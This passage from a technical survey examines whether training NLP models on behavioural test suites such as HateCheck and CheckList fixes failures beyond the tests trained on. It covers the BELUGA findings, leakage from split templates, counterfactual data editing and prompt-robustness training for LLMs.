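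Self-denoising worked both with a specially trained model and with one whose weights stayed fixed, so a team could try it on an LLM that it can't retrain. Gui and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2021 that a spelling corrector be placed in front of BERT. The correction step can cause errors, for example if it "corrects" an unfamiliar name or a misspelling that the user is asking about. A developer who adds this step therefore needs to rerun the tests on clean text as well as on text with typos.

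## Does the repair carry over to failures that were not trained on?

Training a model on a test suite may fix the failures, but the developer can then no longer trust the suite's results without checking further, because the model may have learned the suite's patterns instead of the behaviour. Keeping the suite out of training avoids this problem but does nothing about the failures. Luz de Araujo and Roth call this a dilemma, and they address it by training on some of the tests and scoring the model on others. How much this reveals depends on how different the two groups are.

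### Why a random split leaks

The simplest approach is to shuffle the cases, train on half of them and test on the other half. This tests very little when the cases come from templates, because a test sentence can have near copies in the training data. For example, one AutoTestForge template produces 864 sentences like "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight", all with the expected answer "negative". Each sentence has 15 neighbours that differ from it in a single list entry. If half of the sentences go into training, nearly every test sentence has at least one neighbour among them, since the chance of having none is about 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 33,000.

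A model can also pass the test without the near copies. All 864 sentences contain the word "given", so a model that labels every text containing "given" as negative passes all 432 test cases. It would also mislabel "Given the price, the seats were superb" as negative, but no case from this template would reveal that error.

A tester can reduce the leakage by holding out larger groups of cases, such as every case of one functionality or every functionality of one capability. They can also write new cases for the same functionality in a different way. Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a model for detecting hate speech, on HateCheck's cases and on their own, which GPT-3.5 had written. Its accuracy differed between the two sets by as much as 30 points on three functionalities, including hateful questions and hate expressed by negating a positive statement. It scored over 90% on HateCheck for most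 of these functionalities. Some of the gap may come from generated messages that don't test the intended functionality.

### Training on HateCheck

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models already trained for the task on one of two sets of labelled tweets (about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets) and trained them further on part of the HateCheck suite. They repeated this many times, leaving out a different functionality, target group or capability each time, and compared each model's results with its results before training on the suite.

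| What the model was tested on | Change after training on the suite | p-value (25,000 tweets) | p-value (100,000 tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases of the functionalities in training | Large improvement | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| A target group left out of training | Improvement | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| A functionality left out of training | Smaller improvement | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| A capability left out of training | Slight decline, within chance | 0.72 | 0.17 |
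| Ordinary tweets | Decline | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The last row uses macro-F1, and the other rows use accuracy. Before the models were trained on the suite, macro-F1 was 69.7% for the one trained on the smaller set and 71.7% for the one trained on the larger set.

The improvement for unseen groups is the least surprising. Because the groups share templates, a model trained on "I hate women" has seen nearly all of "I hate immigrants". The improvement is still useful, because a moderation system should protect both groups equally. The model's probability for the correct label also rose from 21% to 98% on an insult to men, a group that the suite doesn't cover.

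Leaving out one functionality doesn't stop the leakage either. HateCheck has five functionalities for altered spelling, such as missing letters and added spaces, and all their cases are hateful. A model that learns from four of them that odd spelling means hate will pass the fifth. The improvement disappeared when training left out one whole capability at a time, with all five spelling functionalities left out together.

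This shortcut caused an error on an ordinary tweet whose writer had put spaces between the letters of a request for a scholarship. The probability that the model gave to the correct label, "not hateful", fell from 98% before the training to 1% afterwards. The researchers looked for the tweets with the largest changes, so this one is not typical, but it suggests a plausible reason for part of the decline on ordinary tweets.

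### BELUGA: damage to ordinary performance

The last stage of training used only the suite, so nothing in it kept these models from losing what they had learned from tweets. In their 2023 study, BELUGA, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested whether adding ordinary data would help. They used CheckList's suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, and compared four ways of training BERT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary test data. For reading comprehension, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly.

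| Training | Sentiment (SST-2) | Duplicate questions (Quora) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Ordinary data, then the suite | 82.3 | 89.4 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary data and the suite together | 91.3 | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary data, then both together | 90.8 | 91.8 | 83.4 |

After training on the suite alone in the second stage, the reading-comprehension model passed about 90% of the suite's test cases but could answer hardly any ordinary questions. Some of the models had adopted what Luz de Araujo and Roth call *degenerate solutions*, where they answered every question with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing.

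The models answered with a full stop only on ordinary passages and invariance tests, and got the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly right. This is probably because the invariance tests are edited SQuAD passages, while the minimum functionality tests are short template texts such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor.", so a model can easily tell them apart. On anything that looks like SQuAD, the suite rewards giving the same answer before and after an edit, and a full stop meets that requirement as well as the right answer does. The sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests had found a similar solution, labelling nearly every film review negative.

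Adding ordinary SQuAD questions to the second stage removes the reward for answering with a full stop, which is wrong for nearly all of them. This prevented almost all of the damage. The remaining 0.9-point drop for sentiment amounts to only four of the 436 test sentences.

The collapse was also partly avoidable. Luz de Araujo and Roth chose the learning rate and other settings based on the models' performance on validation cases from the suite. A developer who also checked ordinary accuracy would have noticed the collapse and might have found settings that avoided it.

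### BELUGA: how much transfers

To measure transfer, the researchers retrained the models with one functionality left out at a time, then one capability, then one of the three test types. They report a score, G, that combines the average pass rate s with the score a on ordinary data:

G = 2sa/(s + a)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The collapsed reading-comprehension model has a G of only 7.3% despite its high pass rate. But G also rises when only ordinary performance improves, so the pass rate is a better measure of transfer. Rearranging the formula gives it:

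s = Ga/(2a − G)

The table shows the pass rates calculated this way, in percent. The models in the last four columns trained first on ordinary data, then on both kinds of data together.

| Task | Before the suite | Functionality in training | Functionality left out | Capability left out | Test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
| Duplicate questions | 63 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
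| Reading comprehension | 56 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

On the functionalities used in training, the repair worked almost completely for all three tasks. On functionalities left out of training, it did little for duplicate questions and almost nothing for reading comprehension. When a whole capability was left out, the reading-comprehension model did worse than before the repair. A developer who tested only the functionalities used in training would miss these weaker results.

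Sentiment is the exception, but some of its gain may come from learning the neutral label and the suite's subject matter. Unlike SST-2, the suite has neutral sentences, and training on any of them teaches the model to give probabilities near the middle, which helps it on other tests with neutral answers. The suite is also largely about airlines, while SST-2 is about films. A model can therefore improve on an unseen functionality without getting better at handling, say, negation.

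Mixing in ordinary data protected ordinary performance, but it didn't consistently improve transfer. The pass rate on functionalities left out of training was slightly lower with the ordinary data than without it for both sentiment (89% versus 91%) and duplicate questions (70% versus 73%). Only reading comprehension clearly benefited, rising from about 45% to 58%, because the mixture prevented the collapse.

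The directional tests for sentiment partly explain the low results for missing test types. The model was already so confident, at 97% on average, that many of these tests were nearly impossible to fail. The training loss on them was close to zero from the start, so the model had almost nothing to learn.

### When training on one test breaks another

Sometimes a repair makes a related failure worse. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. CheckList tests symmetric and asymmetric relations like these as separate functionalities, with almost identical templates. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that a model trained on only one of them can learn to give the same answer whenever two names are swapped, which is always wrong for the other. That model then does worse on the functionality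 it wasn't trained on than a model trained on neither.

The suite also wrongly labelled the second kind of pair "duplicate", and Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected this before training. Training on the original labels would have taught the model the error, and the model would then have passed the same suite.

### Does the training method matter?

Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques that might keep a model from relying on patterns specific to the suite. The last three treat each functionality as a separate group and are meant to learn what holds across groups. The table gives the average G over all three tasks and all the splits. The average was 71.7 before training on the suite.

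| Technique | Ordinary, then suite | Both together | Ordinary, then both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| L2: penalise large weights | 53.2 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Dropout: switch off more of the network at random | 54.7 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Linear probing: train only the last layer | 72.6 | 48.1 | 72.7 |
| Linear probing, then train every layer | 54.6 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation: look for patterns that predict the label in every group | 74.9 | 45.8 | 76.3 |
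| Group DRO: reduce the loss on the worst group | 52.6 | 71.0 | 76.9 |
| Fish: favour changes that help several groups at once | 78.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

In the last column, the best technique is only 0.4 points better than using none. The choice of training data makes a much larger difference. Fish is valuable when the second stage contains only the suite, mainly because it prevented the collapse in reading comprehension. With Fish, the model still got 84% of ordinary reading comprehension questions right.

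The group-based techniques did badly when the model was trained on both kinds of data from the start. Luz de Araujo and Roth suspect that it got too little ordinary data, which counted as one group among as many as 54. The comparison may be unfair to some techniques because the researchers used settings from earlier papers without tuning them for these tasks.

### Editing examples to change the answer

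A developer can also make training examples without templates by having people edit real ones just enough to reverse the correct label, which produces *counterfactually augmented data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to do this for film reviews and natural language inference. Models trained on the original examples often failed on the edited ones, and models trained on the edited ones did worse on the originals. Models trained on both sets did well on both.

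Editing is meant to break misleading patterns. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, a model may learn that "horror" is negative. An editor who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves "horror" in place, so the word now occurs with both labels and no longer helps the model predict the label.

But the original test had the same weakness as a random split of a suite, because the same procedure had produced the edited examples for both training and testing. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models on the edited inference data and tested them on other datasets. The models did no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust to difficult examples. Matching the amount of data matters because adding almost any relevant data can improve a model.

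Joshi and He (2022) describe the evidence as mixed because people edit only some of the words that are relevant to the label. Suppose that 100 film reviews contain the phrase "I watched it twice", and 90 of them are positive. Editors reverse each review's sentiment by changing words like "great" and "dreadful" but leave this phrase alone. The edited copies include 90 negative reviews and 10 positive ones, so the combined data has the phrase in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The model learns to ignore it, although in real reviews it suggests that the writer liked the film. Editing removes useful clues in the same way as it removes misleading ones. Joshi and He also found that it can strengthen misleading patterns already in the data. They conclude that editors need to make more varied changes.

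*COFFEQA* (2026) traces how researchers have since replaced human editors with trained text generators and then with LLMs, which makes the edits cheaper but not necessarily more varied. *SALAD* (2025), for example, tells an LLM which words belong to the parts of speech that most affect the label, and asks it to change as little else as possible. The LLM can still vary its sentences, but the instruction directs it to the clues that are already the most obvious. For natural language inference, the method only turns "follows" examples into "contradicts" examples and vice versa, so it makes no edited examples for the neutral label.

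### Do LLMs trained on one alteration resist others?

Recent studies of LLMs show some transfer to new tasks and prompt formats, but there is less evidence of transfer between very different kinds of edit. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of the instructions, and tested them on 11 datasets for other tasks. They compared this with training on one wording per dataset. The main measure was Rouge-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches the expected text.

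Training on varied wording helped the two smallest models most. With the best ordering of the examples, it raised the average score on each task's worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. The tasks were new, so the models can't simply have memorised the instructions. But after every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance. Several methods significantly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the worst wording.

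Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a method called PPCL, which penalises a model for giving different output probabilities when the wording changes. This resembles BELUGA's loss for invariance tests, except that PPCL also trains on the correct answers. On new examples from the training tasks, both Llama models were more consistent with PPCL than with any other method. On the unseen tasks that advantage disappeared, and Llama 3.2 1B was less consistent with PPCL than with any other method that used several wordings.

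Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, without using labelled data. Their method asks a model each question in several formats, takes the majority answer as correct, and trains the model to give that answer in every format. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on one dataset at a time and tested it on ten others. Average F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairs of training and test datasets, and agreement between formats rose in 64. However, they left out three of the 11 datasets as training sources because the method had worked poorly on them, so the results are probably better than a developer should expect from an arbitrary dataset.

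The researchers also trained the model on five or ten formats and tested it on five others. More training formats generally led to better and more consistent answers, although results on one dataset declined slightly with ten. All of these formats were reasonable ways of asking a question. The researchers did not test typos or other changes to letters and words.

In a more direct test, summarised by Hejabi and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried an earlier method, CoIN, on typos, word substitutions, random text at the end of the instruction, and paraphrases in other languages. CoIN trains a model on paraphrased instructions and makes its internal representations of them more alike. Accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than with ordinary instruction training, so the benefit carried over to other kinds of alteration, but it was small. When Sadrieh and Štefánik reproduced CoIN, it beat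 simple training on varied wording for only one of their four models. They didn't test typos, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

Other studies give less information about transfer between kinds of edit:

- *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) trained models to keep the content of a summary stable when the input changes. A model trained on news articles also did better than those trained with rival methods on altered biomedical papers.
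- In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, a Qwen model trained with half of its instructions damaged did 0.5% better on MMLU when three-quarters of the test instructions were damaged. A gain this small is weak evidence of transfer.
- Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, trained six code-writing models on prompts with changed letters, words or sentences. The harm done by altered prompts usually fell by about 4–6%, while the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by about 1–3%. These overall figures don't show whether training on typos helps with paraphrases.

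### When a repair carries over

Transfer is most likely when the new failure has the same cause as the ones in training. One reading-comprehension test in BELUGA requires a model to work out whom a possessive pronoun such as "his" refers to. Most of the training methods improved performance on this test when the training included the two other tests of the same skill, one with pronouns like "he" and one with "former" and "latter", but they seldom did when the training left out all three. A developer who wants to fix a capability should therefore train on tests of several of its functionalities, and shouldn't expect much improvement in other capabilities.

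The training data also needs examples that make the shortcut fail. For HateCheck's spelling tests, these would be harmless messages with odd spelling. For the questions about couples and liars, the developer needs examples of both kinds of relation. Ordinary data can correct a shortcut that gives wrong answers on everyday text, but not one that rarely affects the answers there.

People who keep looking for new failures can produce varied training examples. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes hate-speech models trained over several rounds on examples that people had written to fool them. The first model labelled 60% of the cases in the HateCheck test suite correctly. The second reached 91% on hateful cases but only 67% on harmless ones, where it did worse than the first. The fourth reached 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones. None of the training examples came from HateCheck's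 templates, so these results are better evidence of learning than a high score after training on the suite. However, *Learning from the Worst* warns that the suite may not be fully independent of the training data, because some of the writers' strategies exploited the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) describes the expected behaviours in the prompt instead of training the model on the test cases, so the model can't memorise their templates. But a tester still has to leave some functionalities out of the instructions to find out whether the model can handle behaviours that weren't described to it.
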